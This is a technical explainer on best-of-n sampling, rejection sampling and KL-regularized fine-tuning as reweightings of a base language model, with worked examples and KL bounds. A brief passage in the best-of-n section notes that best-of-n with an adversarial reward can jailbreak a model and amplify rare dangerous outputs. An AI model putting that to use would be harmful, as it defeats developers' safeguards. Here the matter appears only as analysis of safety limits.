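# Best-of-n, rejection sampling and KL-regularized fine-tuning as reweightings of a base language model

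## Language models as distributions over texts, and what reweighting means

Best-of-n sampling, rejection sampling and KL-regularized fine-tuning are methods for making a language model produce text that scores better on some measure. A language model assigns a probability to every text that could follow a prompt. It learns these probabilities by predicting a large body of human writing, including its faults. Rejection sampling discards samples that fail a test. Best-of-n draws n samples and returns the one with the highest score. KL-regularized fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring text more likely, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

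Best-of-n and rejection sampling leave the model unchanged and use extra computation on every request, while fine-tuning changes the model once. But the three methods are closely related mathematically. Each starts from the probabilities of the base model, meaning the model before the method is applied, and produces or aims at those probabilities multiplied by weights that depend on the score. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) similarly describes alignment as conditioning a base model on evidence about what people prefer. Whether alignment therefore only selects among texts the base model could already produce is a separate, empirical question.

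### The tree of completions

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, including a special end-of-text token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: it exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. A sampling program draws one token, appends it, and repeats until the end-of-text token comes up. The result is a completion, y, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along the way:

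p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(end | y₁ … y_T)

Every factor also depends on the prompt, which the notation leaves out. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a model gives "Canberra" probability 0.7, then a full stop 0.6, then the end of the text 0.9. The completion "Canberra." has probability 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.378. Without the end-of-text factor, the product would be the total probability of all completions that begin with "Canberra.", including longer ones.

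Samples from one prompt share their openings and then diverge, so together they form a tree. In *Multiversal views on language models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) base their account of language models on this tree, treating the models as generators of multiverses. Each fork is a choice of next token, and each completion is a path from the root to a leaf. The probability of reaching a fork is the total probability of the completions that pass through it.

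For p to be a proper distribution over completions, the probabilities of all finite texts must sum to 1, and this can fail. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, give a toy model with two letters. After an "a" it writes another "a" with probability 0.7, stops with probability 0.1, and otherwise writes a "b", after which it writes "b" forever. Its finite texts have a total probability of only one third, and the other two thirds goes to infinite strings. Du and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer's internal vectors stay within a bounded region however long the text grows, so the probability of stopping at each step stays above a positive constant and the text ends with probability 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL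 penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, can therefore treat the model as one distribution over whole sequences, as most of the theory of reweighting does.

### Rewards and verifiers

A reward is a number r(y) assigned to a whole completion y. It may come from a person, a program, or a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. A reward model at best approximates what its designers want, and any such imperfect measure is called a proxy reward.

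A verifier is a reward with only two values, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls binary correctness the natural reward where exact checking is possible, as in mathematics and code. Even there, someone has to decide what counts as the same answer. In *The Invisible Leash* (2025), Wu, Xuan and colleagues tested whether models could write palindromes. They had to remove the spaces from answers such as "k h g a g h k" so that correct palindromes would not fail on formatting.

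An invented prompt with four possible answers is small enough for every method to be worked out on it by hand:

| Answer | Base probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 |
| C | 0.15 | 2 |
| D | 0.05 | 3 |

The mean reward of a base-model sample is 0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.75. Better answers are rarer, and D appears on average once in twenty samples.

### Reweighting

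To reweight a model is to choose a non-negative weight w(y) for each completion, multiply, and rescale:

q(y) = p(y) w(y) / Z, where Z = Σ p(y) w(y)

The normalizing constant Z is the average weight of a sample from the base model, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1. Only the ratios between weights matter, since multiplying every weight by ten also multiplies Z by ten. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, use this formula for several seemingly unrelated tasks. The weights can come from a model of human preferences, from a verifier's judgement of correctness, or from a detector of bad behaviour when a tester wants to find a model's worst outputs.

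In a two-outcome example from Wu and colleagues, the base model answers wrongly with probability 0.9 and correctly with probability 0.1. If wrong answers get weight 1 and correct answers get weight 9, the products are 0.9 and 0.9, their sum Z is 1.8, and the new probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5. This reweighting makes the output less predictable. Applying the same weights again gives probabilities of 0.1 for wrong answers and 0.9 for correct ones, which makes the output more predictable again.

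Three rules for choosing the weights correspond to the methods above:

- Pass/fail: weight 1 for completions that pass a test and 0 for the rest. Korbak and colleagues give the case of a dialogue system that must never curse. Completions with a curse word get weight 0, and all the others keep their probabilities relative to one another.
- Rank among n samples: the weight depends on n and on how a completion's reward ranks among the base model's completions. The size of the gaps between rewards has no effect, so replacing D's reward of 3 with 300 would change nothing.
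- Exponential: weight exp(r/β), where β is a positive number. Here the gaps do count. Each additional β of reward multiplies the weight by e, about 2.72, so a small β favours high rewards strongly. (Wu and colleagues write β for the inverse of this quantity.)

The reweighted distribution is much easier to write down than to sample from. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of exactly 100 tokens, and Z is a sum over completions of every length, with a different value for each prompt. A second difficulty, central to the work of Zhao and colleagues, is that the weight depends on the finished text, but the model generates one token at a time and must choose the first before the rest exists. The correct adjustment multiplies each token's base probability by the average weight of the completions that follow it, then rescales the products to sum to one. If two opening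 tokens have base probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and their completions have average weights 1 and 3, the products are 0.6 and 1.2, and dividing by their sum gives new probabilities of one third and two thirds. Nobody can compute those averages exactly for a real model, so it is important to distinguish the target distribution, which a method would produce if its sampling or training were perfect, from the distribution it actually produces.

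### Support, exact and practical

The support of a distribution is the set of completions with probability above zero. Reweighting can shrink this set but not enlarge it, because if p(y) = 0, then p(y)w(y)/Z = 0 for any finite weight w(y). For example, a fifth answer E in the table with a reward of 1,000 but a base probability of exactly 0 would still have probability 0 after reweighting.

This limit has very little effect on language models. The exponential of a finite score is always positive, so softmax gives every token some probability. A token whose score is 20 below the highest still has about two billionths of the top token's probability. A completion's probability is a product of these positive numbers, so, as Wu and colleagues point out, every finite completion that the generation rules permit is in the support. Theoretical work often starts from this assumption. *When Does Momentum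 Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), for example, assumes a reference model with full support. The exceptions come from rules placed around the model. A developer can mask forbidden tokens or cap the length, and many sampling programs set the probability of the least likely tokens to zero at each step.

If p gives every completion positive probability, then any distribution q over completions is a reweighting of p, with weights w(y) = q(y)/p(y). Even a model that answers every question with the same sentence is a reweighting of the base model. Saying that a method "only reweights" therefore rules out almost nothing. A more informative description also gives the rule that generates the weights and how extreme they have to be.

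This is why recent empirical work uses a practical notion of support in place of the exact one. Wu and colleagues count a question as accessible if the chance of a correct sample exceeds some threshold. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly defines "effective rewardable support" as the rewarded outputs likely enough to appear within a stated sampling budget. Even if 8,192 independent samples contain no correct answer, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a correct answer is still about 1 in 2,700. Reweighting can also move a completion above a practical threshold. A completion with probability one in a million has less than a 1% chance of appearing in 8,192 samples. If it gets a weight of 10,000 and everything else gets a weight of 1, its probability rises to about 1%, and it is almost certain to appear in the same number of samples.

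### KL divergence

The usual measure of how far a reweighted or fine-tuned model has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q, p) = Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / p(y) )

The KL divergence from one distribution to another is the average, over samples from the first, of the log ratio of the first distribution's probability to the second's. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. On the four-answer table it cannot exceed ln 20, about 3.00 nats, the value for a model that always answers D.

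The order of the arguments matters. Take the two-outcome case again, with p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.5):

KL(q, p) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.511

KL(p, q) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.368

The difference between KL(q, p) and KL(p, q) can be infinite when one distribution assigns zero probability to some outcome. If q always answers correctly, so that q = (0, 1), then KL(q, p) is ln 10, about 2.30, while KL(p, q) is infinite, because p sometimes produces wrong answers and q gives them probability zero. When a trained model m approximates a target q, KL(q, m) is called the forward KL and KL(m, q) the reverse KL.

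The penalty in fine-tuning is KL(tuned, base). It is easy to estimate by sampling from the tuned model, adding up the log ratios token by token, and averaging over samples. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) interprets the KL as the expected evidence that a text came from the tuned model and not the base model, when the tuned model did write it. The paper's main argument for the penalty as a safety measure is that it rises sharply when a model starts doing things the base model almost never did. Raising the probability of one completion from 0.50 to 0.51 adds about 0.0002 nats. Raising another from one in a million to 0.01, a slightly smaller absolute change, adds about 0.08 nats, some 400 times as much. The protection is still limited, because a KL of 1 nat is enough to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 9.5%.

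Some evidence also suggests that KL is a useful but rough warning sign for the loss of old skills. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned models on new tasks by supervised training and by reinforcement learning, then measured how much worse they became at unrelated ones. In a toy image task, a quadratic function of KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of training method. For language models, the figure was 71%. These results use KL(base, tuned), whereas the penalty uses KL(tuned, base). *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker correlation of 0.52, which would explain about 27% of the variation on a straight-line fit. It also found that a larger KL did not always go with more forgetting.

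The KL divergence of a fine-tuned model from its base model depends only on the probabilities the two models assign to texts, so it does not measure harm. Suppose a base model opens its answers with a particular polite greeting one time in a million, and fine-tuning makes it do so every time while changing nothing else. The KL divergence is then ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats. Now suppose 1% of the base model's answers to a medical question are dangerous, and fine-tuning makes every answer dangerous without changing the relative probabilities of the dangerous answers. The KL divergence is then ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

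A tuned model can stay close to the base model and still be far from the people the base model imitates. Cohen and colleagues prove that KL does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, and a base model that imitates this person takes it once in a thousand times. If the tuned model is identical to the base, KL(tuned, base) is zero, and KL(trusted, base) is only 0.001. Yet KL(tuned, trusted) is infinite, because the tuned model sometimes takes an action that the trusted person never takes.

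## Filtering samples as conditioning

A program can reweight a base model with a pass/fail verifier by drawing completions from the model until one passes, then returning that completion. The resulting distribution, its distance from the base model and the average number of draws all have exact formulas.

### Sampling until a completion passes

Let v(y) be the verifier's reward for y, and let Z be the acceptance rate, the probability that a single base-model sample passes. For the program to return a particular passing completion y on the third draw, the first two draws must fail, which has probability (1 − Z)², and the third must be y, which has probability p(y). Adding up the same product for every possible draw gives a geometric series:

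q(y) = p(y) × [1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …] = p(y) / Z

Failing completions have probability 0 under q, so q(y) = p(y)v(y)/Z for all y. This is the reweighting formula with weight 1 for completions that pass and 0 for those that fail. By definition, q(y) is also the conditional probability that the base model writes y, given that its completion passes.

If a verifier accepts only C and D in the four-answer table, then Z = 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, and the output is C with probability 0.75 and D with probability 0.25. The mean reward rises from 0.75 to 2.25. C remains three times as likely as D because the verifier accepts both equally, even though D has a higher reward.

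Korbak and colleagues use the same construction for a dialogue system that must never curse, but they define the filter backwards. They set b(x) to 1 if x contains a curse and 0 otherwise, which would produce a system that always curses. They evidently meant the opposite, because they go on to say that texts with curses get probability zero.

Every passing completion has the same ratio q(y)/p(y) = 1/Z, so the average log ratio is simply

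KL(q, p) = ln(1/Z)

In the example, the KL divergence is ln 5, or 1.609 nats. Exact filtering takes an average of 1/Z draws to get the first passing sample, which is five here. The expected number of draws is therefore e raised to the KL divergence.

### The closest distribution that always passes

Many other distributions also pass every time, such as one that always answers D. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, single out the filtered distribution because it has the smallest KL divergence from the base model of them all. To see why, let s be any distribution that always passes, and split its log ratio to the base into two parts:

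KL(s, p) = Σ s(y) ln( s(y)/q(y) ) + Σ s(y) ln( q(y)/p(y) ) = KL(s, q) + ln(1/Z)

The term KL(s, q) is zero if s = q and positive otherwise, so every alternative is further from the base than q is, by exactly KL(s, q). Always answering D has a KL from the base of 3.00, which is 1.39 + 1.61. Splitting answers evenly between C and D has a KL from the base of 1.75.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use this property to argue that the filtered distribution is the right target when training models to reason. It removes wrong answers and keeps all the correct ones in their original proportions. The property depends on the measure of distance. If the base model sometimes fails, the reversed divergence KL(p, s) is infinite for every s that always passes. Under total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, the filtered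 distribution and the even split between C and D are both 0.8 from the base.

Blocking forbidden tokens during generation can also guarantee that every text passes, but it gives a different distribution from filtering. Suppose a model begins with "very" or "quite", each with probability 0.5. After "very" it writes "bad" with probability 0.9 and "good" with probability 0.1, and after "quite" the probabilities are reversed. The rule is that "bad" must not appear. Filtering whole texts gives "very good" probability 0.1 and "quite good" 0.9. Blocking the token "bad" gives each of them 0.5, because the model samples the first word before the rule has any effect. The KL divergence from the base model is 0.69 nats for filtering and 1.20 for blocking.

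A model could avoid this error if it could compute, at each token, how likely the finished text is to pass. Kim and colleagues prove that in some cases no efficient model can do this, assuming P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. They construct a base model that writes out a hard problem followed by a guess at its solution, and a verifier that checks the guess. A token-by-token model of the filtered distribution would have to give probability zero to every problem without a solution, which requires determining which problems have one. This is a worst-case result, and some simple filters can be applied exactly, token by token. Even for those, fine-tuning alone cannot guarantee a pass, because softmax probabilities are never exactly zero.

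### Why rare targets are expensive

At a KL of 10 nats, exact filtering takes about 22,000 draws per answer, and at 20 nats it takes about 485 million. Low acceptance rates arise easily when a text has to meet many requirements at once. If each of 50 sentences passes independently with probability 0.9, the whole text passes about once in 194 draws.

The average acceptance rate over many prompts can hide how many draws rejection sampling needs. Suppose half of all prompts have an acceptance rate of 0.5 and the other half 0.001. The easy prompts take 2 draws on average and the hard ones take 1,000, so the overall average is 501 draws per accepted answer. Estimating it from the average acceptance rate, about 0.25, would give only four. If the base model cannot produce an acceptable answer to some prompt, the program never stops.

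One remedy is to draw from a better starting distribution. Kim and colleagues first train or prompt a model to imitate the filtered distribution, then filter that model's samples. Call the new model a and its filtered output q′, and let Z_a be its acceptance rate. They show that

KL(q, a) = KL(q, q′) + ln(1/Z_a)

Neither term on the right can be negative, so if a is close to the original target q, the final output is also close to q and the acceptance rate is high. Suppose a gives the answers A to D probabilities of 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. The acceptance rate rises from 0.2 to 0.6, so the average number of draws per accepted sample falls from five to 1.7. The filtered output is C two thirds of the time instead of three quarters, an error of 0.016 nats. Kim and colleagues tested the method on texts that had to contain a given string and on stories that had to turn from a negative opening to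 a positive ending. The method raised acceptance rates considerably and kept the output close to the target, although prompting alone produced less varied text.

### Graded acceptance

Filtering can also take account of how good a completion is. Let r_max be the highest reward any completion can get, and accept each draw with probability

exp( (r(y) − r_max) / β )

Completions with the maximum reward r_max always pass. Summing the geometric series as before gives an output distribution proportional to p(y) exp((r(y) − r_max)/β). The constant factor exp(−r_max/β) cancels when we normalize, leaving weights exp(r(y)/β). This reweighting is known as the exponential tilt. It is also the base model conditioned on passing a test, though the test is partly random.

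With β = 1, the four-answer example becomes:

| Answer | Base probability | Chance of acceptance | Output probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.146 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.135 | 0.238 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.368 | 0.323 |
| D | 0.05 | 1 | 0.293 |

The program accepts about 17% of draws, so an answer takes 5.9 draws on average. The KL from the base is only 0.53 nats, and a pass/fail filter with the same KL would need 1.7 draws. The program needs more because the number of draws for exact sampling depends on the largest ratio of target to base probability. Here the largest ratio is D's, 0.293/0.05 = 5.9. In a pass/fail filter, all accepted completions have the same ratio, so the largest ratio is also the typical one.

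A smaller β lowers the acceptance rate, so each accepted completion takes more samples. At β = 0.5 the rate is 7.7%, and as β approaches 0 it falls to 5%, the base probability of D. For a real model, the probability of the single best completion may be far too small for sampling at low β to be practical. When the reward is a verifier, the limit is less extreme because all correct completions share the top reward. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that in this case the tilt approaches the pass/fail filter as β approaches 0.

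A toxicity filter in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) falls between the two, because it accepts every text with probability at least ε. If it always accepts clean texts and accepts toxic ones with probability ε, it samples from the base model tilted by a verifier, with β = 1/ln(1/ε). The minimum probability also limits how much filtering can raise the model's loss on any text. With ε = 0.01, the loss on a 100-token text rises by at most 0.046 nats per token, whereas with ε = 0 the loss on a rejected text would be infinite.

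### An unknown maximum or a limited budget

Graded acceptance requires the value of r_max, which is unknown for a learned reward model. A guess that is too high keeps the output exact but slows sampling. If the program in the example used 5 instead of 3, the acceptance rate would fall to 2.3%, or 43 draws per answer. A guess that is too low distorts the output distribution. With a guess of 2, the formula gives D an acceptance probability of e, which the program caps at 1, so D appears in 13% of outputs instead of 29%.

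*Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (2021) proposes deliberately using a low bound, which gives up exactness to reduce the number of draws. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) measures the error by how much of the target's probability is lost when the ratio of target to base probability is capped. The loss falls on the completions whose probability the method was supposed to raise the most. In the example with a guess of 2, the target loses 18.5% of its total probability, all of it from D.

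In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) estimate the acceptance probabilities from a pool of 64 samples per prompt, then select eight to build training data. A pool can miss the best answers. In the four-answer example, 64 draws contain no D about 4% of the time, and real models have much rarer completions than D. Liu and colleagues also drew the pool with settings that favour likely tokens and exclude all but the top 40 at each step, so they were reweighting a narrower distribution than the model's own.

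A limit on the number of draws causes a different error. *Energy-Inspired Models* (2019) describes a truncated version in which the program returns its last draw whether or not it passes. With the C-or-D filter and a limit of ten draws, about 11% of outputs would fail the test. If the program returned nothing in those cases, its answers would follow the filtered distribution exactly, but about 11% of requests would go unanswered.

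### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n avoids both the unknown maximum and the unpredictable running time. The program draws n independent completions from the base model and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/β). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun and colleagues, 2025) named the method. *Q-Probe* (2024) had already used the same selection rule and described it as an approximation to rejection sampling.

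With n = 1, the output is a base-model sample. As n grows with β fixed, the output approaches the exponential tilt, and as β approaches 0 with n fixed, it approaches ordinary best-of-n. In the four-answer example with β = 1, soft best-of-2 returns D with probability 0.088, compared with 0.05 under the base model and 0.293 under the tilt. The probability is far below the tilt's because two draws rarely include a D.

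Verdun and colleagues bound the remaining error. If t is the tilt and t_n the output of soft best-of-n, then

KL(t, t_n) ≤ ln(1 + CV²/n)

where CV² is the variance of exp(r/β) under the base model divided by the square of its mean. For fixed β the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n once n is large. The proof assumes independent draws and a finite set of possible completions, which a cap on length ensures. In the example CV² is 1.64, so the bound is 0.60 nats at n = 2, where the actual error is 0.26, and 0.016 at n = 100.

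For rewards between 0 and 1, a simpler bound on the error is sinh²(1/(2β))/n. This guarantees an error of at most 0.1 nats with three draws at β = 1 and with about 55,000 at β = 0.1. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, extend the 1/n guarantee to targets that combine several language models and reward models.

Verdun and colleagues also argue that the error cannot in general shrink faster than 1/n, but this looks mistaken. For two equally likely completions, one with three times the weight of the other, an exact calculation gives an error of 0.0077 nats for n = 4 and 0.0017 nats for n = 8. Doubling n therefore cuts the error by a factor of more than four, whereas a 1/n rate would halve it. The proof's own two-outcome example omits a correction of the same order as the terms it keeps. This doesn't affect the upper bound, though that bound can be well above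 the actual error.

Filtering can take very many draws when texts are long. Verdun and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which tokens are independent and the reward is the average of per-token scores between 0 and 1. In this model, the rewards of long texts cluster tightly around the mean. Their inequality implies that finding a text that scores 0.2 above the mean takes, on average, at least about 3,000 draws for 100 tokens and almost 9 million for 200. Choosing token by token would take far less computation, but it would need a reward for every token. Verdun and colleagues acknowledge that tokens in real text are not independent and that the reward usually doesn't add up in this way.

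Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) prove in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* that, for every n, soft best-of-n stays at least as close to the base model as the full tilt does, in the sense that KL(t_n, p) ≤ KL(t, p). "Self-normalized" means that the program divides the n weights by their own sum, so it never needs Z.

They also study an estimate of the KL that uses only these normalized weights, λ₁ to λ_n:

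D = Σ λᵢ ln(n λᵢ)

D is 0 if all the weights are equal and approaches ln n if one dominates. If four draws at β = 1 are A, A, B and C, the normalized weights are 0.08, 0.08, 0.22 and 0.61, and D is about 0.34. The average of D over many sets of draws is at least KL(t_n, p) and less than KL(t, p) + ln 2, where ln 2 is about 0.69 nats. A developer can therefore get an upper limit on the shift using only samples. The results hold even for unbounded rewards, as long as KL(t, p) is finite.

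An earlier bound by Aminian and colleagues uses only n, β and the range of the rewards. In the four-answer example at β = 1, this bound approaches 3 nats as n grows, while the true KL approaches 0.53. The bounds of Phan and colleagues are tighter because they depend on how likely the high-reward completions are under the base model. However, they limit only the output's distance from the base, not its distance from the tilt. With n = 1, for example, the distance from the base is zero, but the method has not improved the output.

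### Two meanings of "rejection sampling"

In statistics, rejection sampling means accepting or rejecting each draw with a probability fixed in advance, as in pass/fail filtering and graded acceptance. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites von Neumann (1951) for the method and notes that many papers on language models use the name for best-of-n. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) treats the two names as synonyms. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), rejection sampling is a training procedure that generates completions, keeps those that a reward model scores highest, and fine-tunes on them. The book lists Meta's Llama 2 chat models and an early Anthropic assistant among the models trained this way.

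Liu and colleagues connect the two meanings. Their program works through a fixed pool of samples and never accepts the same one twice. As β approaches 0, it accepts samples in order from best to worst, which is the selection step of the training procedure.

The difference matters when all the samples are poor. Best-of-n compares draws only with one another, so it always returns one of them. In the four-answer example, the C-or-D filter uses five draws on average, the same number as best-of-5. The filter never returns A or B, but best-of-5 returns one of them 33% of the time, when all five draws are A or B.

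## The best-of-n distribution and its KL bound

The probability that best-of-n returns a given output has a short exact formula, which comes from the distribution of the maximum of n random numbers. The conditioning formula for filters does not apply because best-of-n has no fixed acceptance test.

### The highest of n uniform draws

We can arrange the completions from lowest to highest reward along a line from 0 to 1, giving each one a segment as long as its base probability. In the four-answer example, A covers the line from 0 to 0.50, B from 0.50 to 0.80, C from 0.80 to 0.95 and D from 0.95 to 1. Picking a point uniformly at random and returning the completion whose segment contains it is the same as sampling from the base model.

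Let F(y) be the probability that a base-model sample has a reward of at most r(y), and F⁻(y) the probability that its reward is strictly lower. These are the right and left ends of y's segment. Best-of-n picks n points and keeps the rightmost. All n points fall to the left of a position t with probability tⁿ, so the rightmost point lands in y's segment with probability

q_n(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove this for any finite set of completions with distinct rewards. For best-of-4 on the example it gives:

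| Answer | Base probability | Best-of-4 probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.0625 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.347 | 1.16 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.405 | 2.70 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.185 | 3.71 |

The mean reward rises from 0.75 to 1.713. A comes out only when all four draws are A, which has probability 0.5⁴.

Completions with the same reward share one segment, and the formula gives the probability of the whole group. Breaking ties at random keeps the group's members in their base proportions. With a verifier, there are only two groups, completions that pass and completions that fail. If a single draw passes with probability Z, best-of-n fails with probability (1 − Z)ⁿ, and when it passes, its output follows the filtered distribution exactly.

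Rewards affect the formula only through their order. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues mention this advantage in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), where they use best-of-n to compare measures of summary quality. Their measures were ROUGE, which counts word overlap with a reference summary, and learned reward models. These scores have unrelated scales, but best-of-n gives the same output for a score and for any increasing function of it. A reward model that ranks every completion correctly is therefore as good for best-of-n as a perfect one, even if the differences between its scores are inaccurate.

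### No completion gains more than a factor of n

Best-of-n can return a completion y only if y appears among the n draws. The expected number of times it appears is n p(y), so the probability that it appears at all is at most n p(y). Hence q_n(y) ≤ n p(y) for every completion and every reward. In the example, this bound limits the probability of D under best-of-4 to 0.20, and the actual probability is 0.185.

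The same argument applies to sets of completions. If a base model writes something dangerous once in a million completions, best-of-64 does so at most 64 times in a million, even if dangerous text gets a much higher reward. Limiting only the KL divergence gives a much weaker guarantee. A distribution with a KL of 3.17 nats from the base, the most that best-of-64 can have, could in principle produce the same dangerous text 27% of the time.

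This protection depends on n staying small. With a million draws and a reward that favours the dangerous text, best-of-n returns it 63% of the time. Beirami and colleagues point out that best-of-n with an adversarial reward can jailbreak a model, meaning it can make the model produce outputs its developers tried to prevent.

### The KL formula

Suppose that every completion is so rare that its segment on the line is practically a point, at position u. The ratio of best-of-n probability to base probability is then the derivative of uⁿ:

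q_n / p = n uⁿ⁻¹

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) uses this form, with u = F(y), to describe best-of-n as a reweighting of the base model. The ratio is n for the best completion and falls quickly as u decreases. For n = 64, it exceeds 1 only when u is above 0.936, so best-of-64 makes roughly the best 6% of completions more likely and all the others less likely.

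The KL divergence from the base is the average logarithm of this ratio over the outputs of best-of-n:

KL(q_n, p) = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u)

For the rightmost of n uniform points, the average of ln u is the integral of n tⁿ⁻¹ ln t from 0 to 1, which equals −1/n. The result is

KL(q_n, p) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The table compares this formula with exact values for the four-answer example and for a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other.

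| n | Formula | Exact, four answers | Exact, two equal answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.70 | 0.69 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.79 | 0.69 |
| 1000 | 5.91 | 3.00 | 0.69 |

The formula grows with the logarithm of n, so moving far from the base model takes many samples. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 post by Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao, reports that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per answer to reach 10 nats.

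### From equality to upper bound

For several years, papers treated the formula as exact. The earliest example that Beirami and colleagues cite is from Stiennon and colleagues. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, also lists the paper on WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by browsing the web. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, used the formula to calculate a KL of 3.17 nats for best-of-64, but estimated the KL of their fine-tuned models from 2,000 sampled texts.

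OpenAI's post states in a parenthesis that the formula is exact only if the distribution has no point masses, meaning no single outcome has positive probability, although Beirami and colleagues describe this assumption as implicit in the post's derivation. A language model never meets this condition, because single texts have positive probability.

The two-answer column of the table is the counterexample that Beirami and colleagues use. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only if all n draws are the worse answer, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. The exact KL is

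KL(q_n, p) = ln 2 − h(2⁻ⁿ)

where h(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x) is the entropy of a two-way choice. The KL never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The same thing happens in the four-answer example. From n = 54 onwards the formula gives more than ln 20, the largest KL that any distribution over those four answers can have.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is nevertheless an upper bound for every n and every prompt. Take a completion whose segment runs from a to b. Its contribution to the exact KL is the left-hand side of this inequality:

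(bⁿ − aⁿ) ln( (bⁿ − aⁿ)/(b − a) ) ≤ ∫ n vⁿ⁻¹ ln(n vⁿ⁻¹) dv

with the integral running from a to b. The fraction inside the logarithm is the average of n vⁿ⁻¹ over the segment. The function x ln x is convex, so its value at an average is at most the average of its values, and multiplying by the length of the segment gives the inequality. Adding up all the segments turns the right-hand side into the integral from 0 to 1, which is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

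The inequality is strict when a segment has positive length. Within a segment, the rightmost of n points tends to lie towards the right end, but the output shows only which segment it fell in. This lost information accounts for the whole gap between the formula and the exact KL. For best-of-4 on the example, the exact KL is 0.566 and the formula gives 0.636, a gap of 0.070. A contributes 0.040 of this gap, because it has the longest segment, and D contributes only 0.0002.

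Mroueh reaches the same bound through the data-processing inequality, which states that applying the same procedure to samples from two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them. He starts with the KL divergence between the largest of n exponential random variables and a single one, which is exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n. An increasing function turns these variables into rewards, and a possibly random procedure turns the rewards into completions, so neither step can raise the KL. This proof allows tied rewards and infinitely many completions. It also gives the conditions for equality, which are that the rewards are continuous and each reward corresponds to only one completion.

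Mroueh's method also gives bounds for other measures of distance. The reversed divergence KL(p, q_n) is at most n − 1 − ln n, which is 1.61 nats for n = 4 and 58.8 for n = 64. The bound grows quickly because best-of-n rarely returns poor completions when n is large. In the continuous case, half of the base model's samples fall below its median reward, while best-of-64 returns one of them with probability 2⁻⁶⁴.

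The correction generally favours best-of-n. Stiennon and colleagues found that, at the same average reward, a model trained with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO was further from the starting model than best-of-n was. If the formula overstates the distance for best-of-n, then best-of-n's real advantage in such comparisons is at least as large as reported. More recent theory, such as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025), uses the formula as a bound.

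### How large the gap is

The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to repeat. Beirami and colleagues prove that, for distinct rewards,

gap ≤ 2n(n − 1) Σ p(y)²

The sum is the probability that two independent samples are the same text, and n draws contain n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the bound is four times the expected number of matching pairs. If no completion has a probability above one in a billion, the gap for best-of-1000 is at most 0.002 nats. The bound is useless in the four-answer example because it gives 8.76 nats for n = 4, more than the formula itself gives.

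The gap between the formula and the exact KL becomes large once n is well above 1/ε, where ε is the base probability of the best completion. Best-of-n then returns the best completion almost every time, so the exact KL levels off at ln(1/ε). The formula keeps growing with n, so the gap grows roughly as ln(nε).

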